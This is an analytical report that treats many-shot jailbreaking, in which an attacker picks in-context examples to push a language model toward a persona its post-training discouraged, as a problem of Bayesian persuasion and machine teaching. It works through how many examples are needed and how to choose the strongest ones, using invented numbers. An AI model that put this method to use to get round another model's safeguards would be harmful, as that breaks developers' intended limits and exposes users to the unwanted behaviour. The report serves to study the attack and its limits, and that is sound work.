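# Adversarial choice of in-context examples as a problem of Bayesian persuasion

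## The attack, the theory of persuasion, and how one maps onto the other

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It has learned from a very large body of writing to assign a probability to each possible next word. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training in how to reply. A model's prompt is the text it receives before it answers. Prompts often contain examples, which are question-and-answer pairs that show what sort of answer should follow. Whoever picks the examples has some influence over the next answer, and an attacker can use that influence to bring out behavior that the model's developer tried to train away.

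Economists study a similar problem called Bayesian persuasion. A sender, who prefers some actions to others, decides what a receiver will learn. The receiver then updates its beliefs by the rules of probability and acts on them. Theorems about this problem place limits on what the sender can achieve. Whether those limits also apply to an attacker who picks in-context examples depends on how closely the two problems match.

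### Examples as evidence

Suppose a prompt shows a language model three customer messages, each with a reply that opens with a title and surname and closes with "Yours sincerely". The model's reply to a fourth message will very probably be formal too. If the example replies are chatty instead, the fourth turns chatty. Neither prompt gives an instruction about tone, and the model's weights (the numbers set by training that determine its behaviour) are the same in both cases. In-context learning is this change of behaviour in response to examples in the prompt, with no change to the weights.

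An influential explanation comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. Their own illustration is a list of names and nationalities. After a line about Einstein being German and another about Gandhi being Indian, the early OpenAI model GPT-3 completes a line about Marie Curie with "Polish". Ordinary documents, on their account, have a hidden concept that persists from sentence to sentence; a short biography, say, tends to run from name to nationality to occupation. A program that predicts such documents well has to infer which concept is at work, and it makes the same inference when it meets a row of examples. Its answer is then an average over concepts, each counted according to how probable the prompt makes it:

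P(answer | prompt) = sum over concepts of P(answer | concept, prompt) × P(concept | prompt)

As examples accumulate, the second factor concentrates on a single concept, and the model behaves as though it had selected a task. Xie and colleagues proved this for a simplified setting in which a simple random process with hidden states generates every training document. A string of unrelated examples differs from a normal document, so their theorem requires each example to add more information about the concept than the unusual format removes.

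The comparison with persuasion applies only to in-context learning in which the model recognises a task already familiar from training. *Beyond Prediction* (2026), which reviews the later literature, distinguishes this recognition, which models can do even without correct labels in the examples, from learning a mapping that was absent from training.

What the model recognises may also be a persona, a character with typical views and conduct that the model can speak as. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat personas in this way and write the inference in a form that makes the arithmetic easy. Let T be a target persona, A everything that does not fit it, and x the examples. Bayes' rule in odds form is

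P(T | x) / P(A | x) = [P(T) / P(A)] × [P(x | T) / P(x | A)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds on the target persona after the examples. On the right stand the prior odds, those before the examples, and the likelihood ratio, which says how much more probable the examples are under T than under A. Logarithms turn the product into a sum. If the examples are independent of one another once the persona is given, each adds its own term:

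log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of example 1 + weight of example 2 + …

The log odds of a probability p are log(p/(1−p)), and the weight of an example is the logarithm of its likelihood ratio.

As an invented example, suppose a customer-service model starts with a 1 per cent probability on a chatty persona, which is odds of 1 to 99, or natural log odds of −4.6. Suppose also that each chatty reply in the prompt is three times as probable from a chatty writer as from a formal one, which gives it a weight of 1.1 in log odds. The probability then rises to 3 per cent after one example, 8 after two, 21 after three, 45 after four and 71 after five. The crossover point, where the target persona passes one half, is at 4.6/1.1, or a little over four examples. Equal steps in log odds therefore make the probability rise slowly at first, then quickly, then level off. In real models, later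 examples seem to have less effect than earlier ones, and Bigelow and colleagues add a discount for that.

A reply's weight depends only on the ratio between how often a chatty writer and a formal writer would produce it. If both would produce it equally often, its weight is zero, however striking it is, while even a dull reply has weight if one of them would write it more often.

### The attack in general terms

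Post-training is the stage after general text prediction that turns a model into an assistant and discourages unwanted behaviour. It gives unwanted personas very low prior odds. The attacker controls some part of the prompt, perhaps the whole conversation or perhaps only a document that the assistant will read, and fills it with examples that together provide enough evidence to overcome those odds. The unwanted persona then becomes the best explanation of the text so far, and the model writes its next reply as that persona. The attacker need not request bad conduct anywhere in the prompt. When the prompt holds dozens or hundreds of examples, the attack is called many-shot jailbreaking.

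*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives the general statement. It splits a model's output into a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one with weight α, and proves that for any α above zero, some prompt makes the model behave like the ill-behaved component. This is unsurprising given the log-odds sum, since enough evidence can overcome any prior except one of exactly zero. But proving that such a prompt exists does not settle how long it must be, or what happens when the reader of the evidence has reason to distrust it. Economists have studied the second question.

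### Bayesian persuasion

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) opens with a prosecutor and a judge. The prosecutor is the sender and wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge is the receiver and wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Whether the defendant is guilty is the state, the fact the receiver wants to get right. Neither the prosecutor nor the judge knows the state at the start, and they share a prior over it.

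The prosecutor's power comes from designing the investigation, which means choosing whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order, and what to ask an expert witness. Each design fixes the probability of every possible report given guilt and given innocence. Economists call that whole rule the signal, though in ordinary speech the signal would be the single report that arrives. Cheng and You (2025) set out the order of play in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*. The sender publicly commits to a signal. Chance then determines the state, and the signal produces a message. The receiver, who knows the signal and sees the message, updates by Bayes' rule and takes the best action given the new belief.

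Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor can win convictions more often than defendants are guilty, even though the judge knows exactly why the prosecutor designed the investigation that way. Bayes' rule imposes only one restriction, Bayes plausibility, which requires that the judge's posteriors, averaged over all possible reports, equal the prior.

This result depends heavily on commitment, meaning that the prosecutor cannot alter or hide the report once it is in. Other models of communication give the sender less power to commit. In cheap talk, the sender may say anything without penalty, and, as *Information Bargaining* (2025) points out, the receiver does not know the sender's rule in advance. In disclosure models, the sender must tell the truth but may leave some of it out. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend their stronger assumption by citing real institutions, such as the duty of American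 prosecutors to hand over evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals that accept only trials whose designs were publicly registered beforehand. They also prove that a sender does at least as well with commitment as in any of the other communication games. Their results therefore give an upper bound on the sender's gain where commitment fails, so long as the receiver still updates correctly.

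### Who has joined the two subjects so far

Researchers in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, have taken an interest in this theory and mostly treat the AI as the sender. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), invites such work. One of its open problems is whether people who know that a misaligned AI is trying to deceive them could set rules, such as limits on the form of its messages, that would make revealing more the AI's best strategy.

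Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, analyze a case of this kind in which a human guesses a list of yes-or-no facts and scores a point for each correct guess. The AI sees the facts and wants as many "yes" guesses as possible. When the AI picks a rule that is best for itself, the human's expected score is at most one and a half times what they would score by guessing from the prior alone. If the facts are independent of one another, their expected score is no higher than it would be from the prior alone. The proof requires the sender to commit to its rule, but it does not depend on which party is the machine, so it would also hold for a human sender and a Bayesian model. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), the senders are several competing AIs, each misaligned in a different way, that talk to one person.

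Fewer papers make a model the receiver. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small model announces a signalling strategy and then passes selected information to a large model to help it answer better. This is close to the attack, but with a benign aim. Cheng and You use language models as both sender and receiver, but the sender presents arguments on debate topics, and the receiver's action is a change of stance.

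The closest formal work is *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026), which studies how people adapt environments, knowingly or not, to AI agents that make choices. They analysed more than six million Etsy product listings and found that, after ChatGPT's release, listings carried 0.143 bits more information that a model could use to predict whether an AI agent would select the product. This was over 40 per cent of the largest possible increase. A study with human readers found no significant change for them. Their theory replaces the perfect Bayesian receiver with one limited to what a given class of models can compute. But it rewards both sender and receiver for accurate prediction, so the sender's best choice is also the receiver's best, whereas an attacker's interests oppose the receiver's.

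None of these papers treats the policy for choosing examples as the signal and a persona as the state, and as of early December 2026 no other paper appears to work out the whole correspondence. The right-hand column of the table is therefore an illustration, not a published result.

| | Prosecutor and judge | Choice of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The prosecutor | An attacker who controls part of the prompt |
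| Receiver | The judge | The language model |
| State | Whether the defendant is guilty | Which task or persona the text really calls for |
| Prior | The probability of guilt before the investigation | The probability of each persona before any examples, as post-training leaves it |
| Signal | The design of the investigation | The policy for choosing examples |
| Message | The report | The examples in the prompt |
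| Action | Convict or acquit | The next reply |
| What the sender wants | A conviction, whatever the truth | A reply in the character of the target persona |
| What the receiver wants | The just verdict | A reply that suits the true task or persona, in the sense that training rewards such replies |
| Commitment | The law compels a full report | None |

### Three doubts about the fit

The row for the state is the weakest. A defendant is guilty or innocent before the investigation starts, and a forensic test is informative because its result depends on which is true. A persona is a hypothesis within the model's account of a text. The attacker does not observe it, but Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor does not observe guilt either. The problem is that an attacker with a fixed target sends the same examples whatever the state. Those examples have a likelihood ratio of one, so a receiver that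 knew the attacker's policy would keep its prior. The analogy can be repaired by considering everyone who writes prompts. Most of them choose examples sincerely, to show the conduct they want, so examples in general do carry information about what the text calls for. The attacker is then more like an impostor among honest witnesses than like the prosecutor.

Unlike the sender in standard Bayesian persuasion, an attacker does not commit to a policy and can try many sets of examples and keep the one that works. Recent theoretical results differ on how much a sender loses without commitment. In *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), the sender gathers evidence in private and chooses what to disclose. It still gets the full-commitment payoff if it can always run at least one experiment and the receiver has some "punishing" response that the sender never prefers to the actions in the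 commitment solution. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026), the sender publicly commits to one experiment but can run more in secret. No equilibrium delivers the commitment payoff if the receiver is unsure enough how many more there could be and the sender would gain by picking among the results. Senders in both models can hide results but cannot forge them. An attacker can also invent examples, which makes the attack somewhat closer to cheap talk.

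Unlike the judge, who sees the design of the investigation, a model sees only the examples. The theory of Xie and colleagues assumes that each example is drawn independently from one concept, not chosen by anyone. A receiver that updates on this assumption when it is false is called naive, while a sophisticated receiver allows for the sender's motives and for what the sender may have left out. Five chatty replies drawn at random from a company's files are strong evidence of the company's style, but five that someone searched for among ten thousand are almost no evidence, because almost any company's files would contain five. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) includes both kinds of receiver in a model of information design, with humans as the receivers. A language model may be neither kind. Frey and Ethayarajh call exact Bayesian updating intractable for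 a model that reads free text, and *Information Design With Large Language Models* (2025) allows for "framing", wording that may shift a belief in ways Bayes' rule would not justify.

Which theorems apply depends on what the model believes about how the examples were chosen. If the model knows the attacker's policy for choosing them, Kamenica and Gentzkow's results hold, and Bayes plausibility limits what the attacker can expect to achieve. If it takes the examples at face value, that limit does not apply, and the attacker's problem reduces to the sum of weights worked out above. If it suspects selection but does not know the policy, the relevant theory is that of disclosure, in which the omission of examples is itself evidence.

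## Theory: what an attacker can achieve when the model knows how examples are chosen

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's courtroom example, 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge gets a utility of 1 from a just verdict and 0 from an unjust one, so she convicts when guilt is at least as probable as innocence. (When the two are equally probable, she is indifferent, and Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that she does what the prosecutor wants.) The prosecutor gets 1 from any conviction. If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone, because the probability of guilt is only 30 per cent. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts the 30 per cent who are guilty.

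The prosecutor does best with an investigation that reports "guilty" for every guilty defendant and for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, 60 then receive a "guilty" report, 30 of them guilty and 30 innocent. A judge who reads such a report puts the probability of guilt at exactly one half, and convicts. So 60 per cent of defendants go to prison, although the judge knows that 70 per cent are innocent.

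Under this design the judge never acquits a guilty defendant. If the investigation cleared some guilty people, the prosecutor could report them as guilty instead, which would add convictions and make the "guilty" report more believable. When the judge convicts, she is only just willing to. If she were more confident than she needed to be, the prosecutor could report a few more innocent people as guilty and she would still convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that both properties hold far more generally. The judge ends up no better off than with no investigation. Acquitting everyone gives her 70 just verdicts in 100, and so does following the reports, with 30 just convictions and 40 just acquittals.

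### Bayes plausibility and the concave closure

The judge's belief is one half after 60 per cent of reports and zero after the other 40 per cent, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3, which is the prior, as Bayes plausibility requires. In symbols, if τ(μ) is the probability of posterior μ, and μ₀ is the prior, then

sum over posteriors of τ(μ) × μ = μ₀

Conversely, Kamenica and Gentzkow show that every distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior can be produced by some signal. In state ω, the probability of sending the message that leads to posterior μ should be μ(ω) × τ(μ) / μ₀(ω). For example, the probability that the investigation reports "guilty" when the defendant is innocent is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.7, or three sevenths. The prosecutor can therefore first choose the distribution of beliefs he wants the judge to have, then work out an investigation that produces it.

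A sender can find the best spread by plotting its expected payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is a step, at 0 for every belief below one half and at 1 from one half upwards. By mixing two beliefs in the right proportions, a sender can reach any point on the straight line between the corresponding points of the graph. The highest curve that such mixing can reach is called the concave closure. It is also the lowest concave curve that never falls below the graph, where concave means that the curve never dips under a straight line between two of its own points. Kamenica and Gentzkow proved that the sender's best payoff equals the height of the concave closure at the prior. In the courtroom example, the closure rises in a straight line from 0 at belief zero to 1 at belief one half and then stays flat. Its height at the prior of 0.3 is 0.6, which is therefore the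 prosecutor's best payoff.

For any yes-or-no decision with a prior p below the threshold t, the same construction raises the posterior to the threshold with probability p/t, which is the maximum possible. If the posterior reaches t with probability q, then the average posterior is at least q × t. This average must equal p, so q can be at most p/t. When the receiver knows the policy behind the prompts, this bound limits how often such prompts can occur, but a single prompt can still push the posterior as close to certainty as the attacker likes.

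### When persuasion gains nothing

A sender gains nothing from persuasion if the receiver already takes the sender's favourite action by default, as the judge would with a prior of one half or more, or if the prior is zero. Kamenica and Gentzkow state more generally that persuasion fails whenever there is no belief at which the sender would prefer the receiver's informed action to her default one.

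Persuasion also gains nothing when the payoff graph is already concave, because the closure then coincides with the graph. This includes straight lines. For example, if a judge set prison sentences in exact proportion to her belief in guilt, a prosecutor who wanted the longest possible sentence could not raise the average. The years added by reports that raised her belief would be offset, on average, by the years removed by reports that lowered it.

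The prosecutor can persuade the ordinary judge because small changes in her belief around the prior don't change her decision. Bad news doesn't hurt him, since she was going to acquit anyway, and good news can lead her to convict. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that with finitely many actions, the receiver's response is flat around the prior except in knife-edge cases. When it is flat, the sender gains if there is any information he would share.

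What an attacker can achieve against a language model depends largely on how the model's compliance varies with its belief. If the model samples its reply from the weighted average that Xie and colleagues describe, it speaks as the target persona with probability equal to that persona's posterior, which is the straight-line case. If it instead chooses the single best response to its belief, it has a threshold, as the judge does.

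### An illustration with 10 per cent attackers

The following example is original, and its numbers are invented. An assistant has 1,000 users, of whom 100 are attackers. Of the 900 honest users, 18 (2 per cent) have a legitimate need for some behaviour that post-training discourages. One might be a toxicologist who wants frank answers about poisons. These 18 choose examples that show what they need, while the other 882 want other things and send different prompts. Each attacker can choose whether to imitate the 18, and the model has only the prompt as evidence. The state is whether a given user has a legitimate need, and the prior probability that they do is 1.8 per cent.

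Suppose first that the model complies only at a posterior of 50 per cent or more. By the p/t formula, it can comply with at most 0.018/0.5 = 3.6 per cent of users, or 36 people. At least half of these must have a legitimate need, so at most 18 of the 100 attackers can succeed, however good their imitation. To reach that maximum, exactly 18 attackers must imitate the legitimate users and the other 82 must refrain from doing so. The model then receives 36 such prompts, half of them legitimate, and complies with all of them.

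At a 50 per cent threshold, the cap limits attackers only when they outnumber the people they imitate. If only 10 of the 1,000 users were attackers, about 20 honest users would have a legitimate need. All 10 attackers could imitate them and succeed, because the posterior would still be about 66 per cent. With these proportions, attackers must exceed roughly 2 per cent of users before the cap limits them. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent tightens the cap. In the original population, at most 20 prompts would then succeed, 2 of them from attackers.

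Suppose instead that the model complies with a probability equal to its posterior. The payoff graph is then a straight line, so the expected number of users who get the behaviour is 18 in 1,000 whatever the attackers do. But the attackers still have a reason to act, because they can change who those users are. If all 100 imitate the legitimate users, the model receives 118 similar prompts, gives each a posterior of 18/118, or about 15 per cent, and complies with about 15 per cent of them. On average, 15 of the successful users are attackers and fewer than 3 are legitimate. The theorem's result that persuasion "gains nothing" applies to the total, so legitimate users such as the toxicologist can still lose out.

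| Attackers who imitate, out of 100 | Posterior | Successes with a 50 per cent threshold | Successes with proportional compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 18 legitimate, 0 attackers | 18 legitimate, 0 attackers |
| 18 | 50% | 18 legitimate, 18 attackers | 9 legitimate, 9 attackers |
| 100 | 15% | none | 2.7 legitimate, 15.3 attackers |

Real compliance may lie somewhere between a step and a straight line. If the odds of compliance were the square of the posterior odds, for instance, the payoff graph would be S-shaped. Its concave closure would allow about 22 successes per 1,000 users, compared with 18 for the straight line and 36 for the step. The best posterior to aim for would be about 71 per cent, because without a sharp threshold, extra conviction always raises the chance of compliance.

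### What commitment does

The threshold model's cap of 18 per cent assumes that 82 attackers refrain from a trick that is working for the other 18. Nothing holds them to this. Each of them would do better to join in, and the nineteenth imitator already pushes the posterior below one half. If all of them join in, it falls to 15 per cent and the model refuses everyone who sends such a prompt, including the 18 legitimate users. (A model that took the examples at face value would instead comply with all 118.)

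The prosecutor is in the same position. Kamenica and Lin (2024), in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication*, point out that if he could say anything after learning the truth, he would always say "guilty". The judge would then ignore him and always acquit, so his conviction rate would fall from 60 per cent to zero. The paper also proves that, with finitely many states and actions and outside knife-edge cases, a sender gains from commitment exactly when his best signal involves randomness. The prosecutor's best investigation involves randomness because chance decides which innocent defendants it reports as guilty. The attackers' best policy does too, because it has to pick 18 people out of 100 who all want the same thing. If the prosecutor could commit but not randomise, his best option would be full disclosure, with a conviction rate of 30 per cent. Attackers under the same restriction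 would have to imitate all together or not at all, and none would succeed either way.

Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, show geometrically what a sender who cares only about the receiver's action loses without commitment. Without it, he will use two different messages only if both bring the same payoff, since otherwise he would always send the better one. He can therefore join points on the payoff graph only with horizontal lines, which produce a lower curve, the quasiconcave envelope, in place of the concave closure. The gap between the two curves is the value of commitment. When the payoff only ever rises with belief, horizontal lines add nothing to the graph. So a finer scale of responses, such as partial help at moderate beliefs, would not benefit an uncommitted sender as long as more belief in a legitimate need always brought more help.

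Uncommitted senders can do better when the receiver has more than one thing to find out. Lipnowski and Ravid describe a think tank that prefers one reform to another, and either reform to the status quo. A lawmaker thinks each reform is equally likely to be the good one and will pass a reform only if the probability that it is good is at least three quarters, so without advice neither passes. The think tank can make itself credible by sometimes recommending the reform it likes less, and in equilibrium this gives it the same payoff as if that reform always passed. The nearest counterpart in the attack would be a model that is willing to help with either of two tasks once it is confident which one the user means. An uncommitted sender could then gain by giving up some of its influence over which task the model chooses.

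The complete collapse in the threshold example also requires that attackers lose nothing by imitating. Suppose each imitator loses a quarter of what success is worth, perhaps in effort or in closed accounts. In equilibrium, 18 of the 100 attackers then imitate, just enough to make the model indifferent between complying and refusing. The model complies a quarter of the time, so attackers gain nothing on average by imitating. On average, 4.5 legitimate users and 4.5 attackers succeed. If the loss were half of what success is worth, 9 of each would succeed. A larger loss helps legitimate users because the model can comply more often without attracting more attackers.

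### Can habit replace commitment?

Attackers as a group can be predictable even though no contract binds them to a strategy, because many copy a technique they have read about and never refine it. If the share who imitate legitimate users stays steady for long enough, a developer could learn that share from past cases, and the model could respond as if the attackers had announced it.

Lin and Chen (2024), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, study a sender who cannot commit and a receiver who does not know the signal and learns from repeated play how to respond to each message. They mainly require the receiver to have low regret, meaning that over many rounds it does almost as well as the best fixed way of responding to messages. The sender can then get close to the full commitment payoff by using the same strategy in every round. The shortfall is at most on the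 order of the square root of the receiver's average regret, and it shrinks towards zero as the receiver learns.

Lin and Chen prove that the sender cannot get more than the commitment payoff if the receiver has low swap regret, which means that no rule of the form "whenever I did this, I should have done that instead" would have improved the receiver's results much. Some weaker learners, which respond to the average of past results, do not have low swap regret, and a sender who changes strategy over time can sometimes get considerably more from them. A low-regret model that can only comply or refuse also has low swap regret, because replacing every "comply" with "refuse" gives the same result as refusing throughout.

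Suppose that all 100 attackers in the invented population hold back for 100 days while the pattern of examples builds up a clean record, and then all of them imitate it every day. A model that judges the pattern by its whole record will keep complying for about 22 days, until the share of legitimate cases falls below one half. Over the 122 days, the attackers succeed 22/122 of the time, which is again 18 per cent, so holding back changes only when they succeed.

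Learning from a finite record also makes the optimal signal risky for the sender. *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, 2025) studies a sender who does commit, but whose receiver has to estimate the signal by counting which states followed which messages. The paper's bound on the sender's loss shrinks with the number of past rounds, and grows with the number of different messages and as the posteriors approach the receiver's threshold. Kamenica and Gentzkow's best signal puts a posterior exactly on the threshold, where the bound gives no guarantee. In the illustration, if the true share of legitimate users behind a pattern is 50 per cent, a model that has seen 100 labelled cases will estimate less than half about 46 per cent of the time, and refuse. If only 12 attackers imitate instead of 18, the true share is 60 per cent and the model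 makes that error about 2 per cent of the time. Attackers facing a model that learns would therefore have to imitate legitimate users less often than the theorem suggests.

All this assumes a receiver that extrapolates from the record. A receiver that also considers the sender's motives is harder to persuade. *Repeated communication with private lying costs* (Pei, 2023) repeats the prosecutor's problem indefinitely, with a new receiver each period who can see every past state and recommendation. If the sender's motives are common knowledge, his payoff is never higher than it would be if he always told the truth, however patient he is. To be believed, he must sometimes admit that the state is bad. He will do this only if admitting it gives him as high a long-run payoff as lying, so always admitting it must be among his best strategies, and that gives him only the payoff from always telling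 the truth. In the illustration, that payoff is 18 successes, none of them by attackers.

Pei's sender can recover much of the loss if receivers are unsure how much he dislikes lying. A less scrupulous sender can then build a reputation by acting like a more scrupulous one, and his best payoff approaches the commitment payoff as the strongest possible dislike of lying approaches the benefit from deceiving. *Persuasion for the long run* finds that a public record can also substitute for commitment if it publishes only coarse summaries of past accuracy. But both results need a single long-lived sender with a record to protect. An attacker with a throwaway account has no such record, and a pattern of examples may have a good record but doesn't belong to any one sender.

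Another difficulty is that the receivers in Pei's model, and in that of Probine and colleagues, learn the true state after each round. A developer usually sees the prompts but seldom learns which users really were toxicologists. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu (2022) study how much of the commitment payoff a sender keeps when the receiver can check only the overall proportions of the messages. A sender who cares only about the receiver's action loses nothing, because she gains nothing by changing which states get which message while keeping the proportions fixed. A used-car seller who would rather keep the good cars loses all the benefit of commitment. She can pass bad cars and fail an equal number of good ones without changing the proportions, so buyers ignore her grades. A school that prefers to place its able students has no reason to swap grades in this way, so its grades stay credible.

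Jain (2026), in *Dynamic Cheap Talk Without Feedback*, shows how repeated play can hold a sender's messages to fixed proportions. The receiver sets a quota for each message within a long block of rounds and treats any uses beyond the quota as a different message. A single patient sender who cares only about the receiver's action can then earn the full persuasion payoff. The result allows each player to fall very slightly short of its best response. Jain contrasts it with work by Kuvalekar, Lipnowski and Ramos, who require exact best responses and find that repetition does not help this kind of sender.

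A quota of 36 prompts per 1,000 users would suit one organisation that controlled all 100 attackers. It could send 18 imitations, leaving room for the 18 legitimate users, and would have no reason to send more. If the attackers acted independently, all 100 would compete with the 18 legitimate users for the 36 places. Only about 15 per cent of the places would then go to legitimate users, and a model that took this into account would stop honouring the quota.

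Perhaps most attackers choose examples by a fixed habit and only a few adapt. Commitment then holds only with some probability, a case that Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin (2022) analyse in *Persuasion via Weak Institutions*. In their example, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to attract investment, and with some probability the bank resists her interference and publishes what the report finds. When that probability is two thirds, the leader can obtain an average investment of 4/3. When it is even slightly lower, she can obtain at most 1, the same as with no report. They prove that in every problem where persuasion can help the sender, a sudden drop of this kind occurs at some prior and some probability of commitment.

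The illustration has a similar sharp threshold. If 82 of the 100 attackers never imitate legitimate users and the other 18 always do, all 18 succeed. If one more attacker starts imitating them, the posterior falls to 18/37, just under 49 per cent, and all 19 fail, as do the legitimate users. Habit can replace commitment here only if more than four fifths of attackers habitually don't imitate legitimate users, and each success gives those attackers a reason to start.

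When two sides learn at very different speeds, the slower one in effect moves first and the faster one responds, as *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar et al., 2021) shows. If a spam filter retrains every few hours and spammers change their emails once a week, the spammers have to choose emails that will do well against the retrained filter, much as a committed sender would. If the filter stays in place for months, the spammers adapt to it.

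A language model's weights usually stay fixed for weeks or months, while an attacker can try many prompts in an afternoon. The developer therefore commits first, unless a quickly updated filter stands in front of the model. A developer who weighs errors as in the threshold model, and who expects all 100 attackers to exploit a permissive rule for this kind of prompt, would commit to refusing. The 18 legitimate users could then get help only if something other than their examples distinguished them from the attackers.

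## Theory: what an attacker can achieve when the model takes examples at face value

The ceiling of 18 successful attackers in 100 holds only if the model accounts for how often attackers imitate legitimate users. A naive model updates as if every example were drawn at random from an honest user's work, so its prior is based only on honest users. In the same invented population, 18 of the 900 honest users have a legitimate need, which gives a prior of 2 per cent, or log odds of −3.89.

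Suppose each example is weaker evidence than before and adds 0.5 to the log odds. A user with the need is then about 1.65 times as likely to write such an example as a user without it. The posterior is 40 per cent after seven examples, 53 after eight, 89 after twelve and 98 after sixteen. An attacker who sends eight examples therefore always passes the 50 per cent threshold. All 100 attackers can do this at once, because one attacker's imitation doesn't affect how the model interprets another's examples.

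Bayes plausibility does not prevent this, because it constrains only the average posterior over the messages that the model's assumptions predict. If honest users had produced all the examples at random, the model's posteriors would average 2 per cent, and it would rarely be misled by accident. For text written by users without a legitimate need, the likelihood ratio averages exactly 1, so it can reach the 49 needed for a posterior of one half in at most one case in 49. Attackers, however, choose their examples to raise this ratio. Across the 100 attackers, none of whom has a legitimate need, the average posterior is 53 per cent.

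The attacker's best policy is to rank the available examples by likelihood ratio and show the highest. Suppose writers with the target persona give reply type A 60 per cent of the time and other writers give it 15 per cent of the time. A type A reply then has a weight of log 4, or 1.39, and any other reply has a weight of −0.75. Replies drawn at random from a writer with the target persona add 0.53 each on average, so about seven or eight are needed to raise the model's probability for the persona above one half. An attacker who shows only type A replies needs three. A sincere writer with the persona would produce three in a row only 22 per cent of the time, but a naive model updates as if the replies had been drawn at random.

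This ranking works only if the examples are independent given the persona. If every persona is about equally likely to repeat a reply it has already given, a second copy of that reply adds almost no weight, and the attacker has to choose the examples as a set to maximise their combined weight.

### Machine teaching

Computer scientists have studied this problem under the name machine teaching. A teacher knows what a learner should end up believing and designs data to lead it to that belief. *An Overview of Machine Teaching* (Zhu, Singla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a learner that has to find the point between 0 and 1 at which labels change from negative to positive. To locate it within 0.001, the learner needs on the order of 1,000 random examples, or around ten if it can choose which points to have labeled. A teacher who knows the point needs to provide only two examples, one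 just on each side of it.

The version for Bayesian learners comes from Zhu (2013), in *Machine Teaching for Bayesian Learners in the Exponential Family*. If D is the set of examples, the teacher's problem is to choose D so as to minimise

−log P(target | D) + effort(D)

The first term falls to zero as the learner becomes certain of the target. The second is a penalty for the examples, in the simplest case a fixed amount c for each. The teacher knows the learner's prior and how it computes likelihoods. The learner is a naive receiver, because it assumes that its data are independent random draws and is, in Zhu's word, "oblivious" to the fact that someone designed them.

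Zhu mentions attackers who plant misleading training data as one kind of teacher, and Zhu and colleagues formulate this attack as a special case of the general problem. Zhu's learner consists only of a prior and a likelihood, so the same mathematics applies to any model that does Bayesian inference on its prompt, even though in-context examples don't change the model's weights as training data does.

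Zhu solves a small case in full. The learner sees numbers and has to decide which of two bell curves produced them, one centred at −1/4 and the other at +1/4, both with a variance of one half. It starts at even odds, and the teacher wants it to settle on the left-hand curve. With these settings the weight of a number x in favour of that curve is simply −x, so numbers further to the left are stronger evidence. Zhu confines the numbers to the range from −d to d, which makes d the greatest weight that one example can have. The best set is then n copies of −d, where

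n = (1/d) × log(d/c − 1)

rounded to a whole number, or zero if the formula gives a negative one. In other words, the teacher adds examples until the probability still left on the wrong curve has fallen to c/d. Beyond that point another example costs more than it gains.

The same stopping rule applies to an uneven prior, which only adds a starting term to the sum. (This extension is original to this report.) If the prior is 2 per cent and each example weighs 0.5 and costs 0.05, the attacker stops after 12 examples, when the remaining doubt is about 10 per cent. If each example costs 0.49 or more, the attacker sends none. Zhu notes this second outcome, in which the best teaching is "to not teach at all". An attacker who cares only about passing a 50 per cent threshold sends either eight examples or none, depending on whether success is worth the cost of eight.

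Zhu also finds that the best examples often exaggerate the target. In one case, the target source produces three kinds of item in the proportions 10, 30 and 60 per cent, while the learner's prior strongly favours the first kind. With a penalty of 0.3 per item, the best set that Zhu's method finds has none of the first kind, two of the second and eight of the third. A set of one, three and six matches the target exactly but scores worse (4.51 against 2.65, where lower is better) because it does nothing to offset the prior. With no penalty, the method keeps adding examples, and it had reached 3,215 when the software hit its limit. Zhu calls this "brute-force teaching". Many-shot jailbreaking is similar, since adding examples to a long prompt takes the attacker very little effort.

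### Three theorems about language models

Zhu's learner is Bayesian by definition. To apply the results to language models, one has to show, or at least assume, that these models infer hidden sources from text.

For Xie and colleagues, the random process behind each training document is a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a word from each. The document's concept sets the probabilities of the moves. They also assume that the language model has learned the distribution of these documents perfectly, that the concept behind the prompt is one of those in training, and that some neutral mark, such as a line break, separates the examples. Their requirement that each example outweigh the unusual format takes this form for every rival concept:

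evidence per example against the rival > error from the abrupt start of an example + error from the separating mark

The left side sums one Kullback–Leibler divergence for each word in the example. Each divergence is the average weight of evidence that text from one source provides against its having come from another. Under these conditions, as the number of examples goes to infinity, the model's most probable answer becomes the best possible answer for the concept in the prompt.

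This result holds only in the limit and doesn't give the number of examples at which the concept outweighs the others. It also assumes random examples, so it doesn't cover those an attacker selects, although the Bayesian sum used in the proof would still apply to them. The supporting experiments used small models and artificial text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, as the theory predicts. But reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 per cent, whereas a plain sum of weights would not depend on order. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) lists two questions that the framework leaves open for real models: how they acquire concepts from their training text, and how examples locate the right one.

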